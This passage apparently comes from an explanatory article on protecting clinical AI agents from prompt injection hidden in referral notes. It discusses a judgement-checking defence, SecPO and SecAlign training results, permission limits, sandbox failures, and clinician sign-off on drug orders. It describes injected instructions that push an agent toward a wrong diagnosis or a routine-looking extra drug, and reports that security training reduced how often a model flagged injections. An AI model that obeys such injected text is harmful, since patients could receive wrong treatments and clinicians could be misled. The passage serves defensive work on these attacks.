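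The defence in the table builds on this by having a model separate findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgements. If any judgement supports the system's answer, another model call checks each judgement against the findings and removes any that the findings don't support. The system then decides again. The check depends on the findings being true, so a hospital should take blood results from the laboratory system rather than the referral note.

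These systems answered questions and did not place orders. Chen and colleagues tested SecPO on DTap, which includes simulated medical tasks. They describe one task in which the model ignored an instruction to give a wrong diagnosis, but they do not report a separate success rate for the medical tasks. No published test of this training appears to cover an agent that places clinical orders. There may be few such agents to test. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of healthcare agents and found that about 59% did not implement treatment planning or prescribing.

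### Permissions and clinician sign-off

Training makes the agent less likely to obey an injected instruction, and permission limits restrict the damage if it does. The agent in the example needs to read one patient's record and draft one order, but not to open other records, send email, sign prescriptions or save text from the referral note in its memory. Software outside the model can enforce these limits however persuasive the note is. But an agent allowed to draft an apixaban order can still enter the wrong dose. Chen and colleagues also note that even sandboxes, which isolate software from the rest of a computer, have failed.

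A clinician should therefore approve each order before it takes effect. The screen should show the dose beside the laboratory's own creatinine result and the sentence in the note that gives the reason for treatment. When the vote is too close to certify, the clinician should see the case without a suggested order.

The clinician also needs to know when a note contains a suspicious instruction, and training can make an agent worse at reporting one. In a test described in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), an ordinary Llama model flagged 89.8% of injections when asked to, while the SecAlign version flagged 54.6%. A separate detector could flag these instructions instead.

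The developer can't multiply the failure rates of the model and the clinician to get a combined rate, because their errors may be correlated, like those of an agent and its judge. Attacks that still work after training tend to make the extra drug look like a routine part of the treatment, which could also mislead a busy clinician. A pharmacist who works out the dose from the hospital's records before reading the agent's explanation is less likely to make the same mistake.
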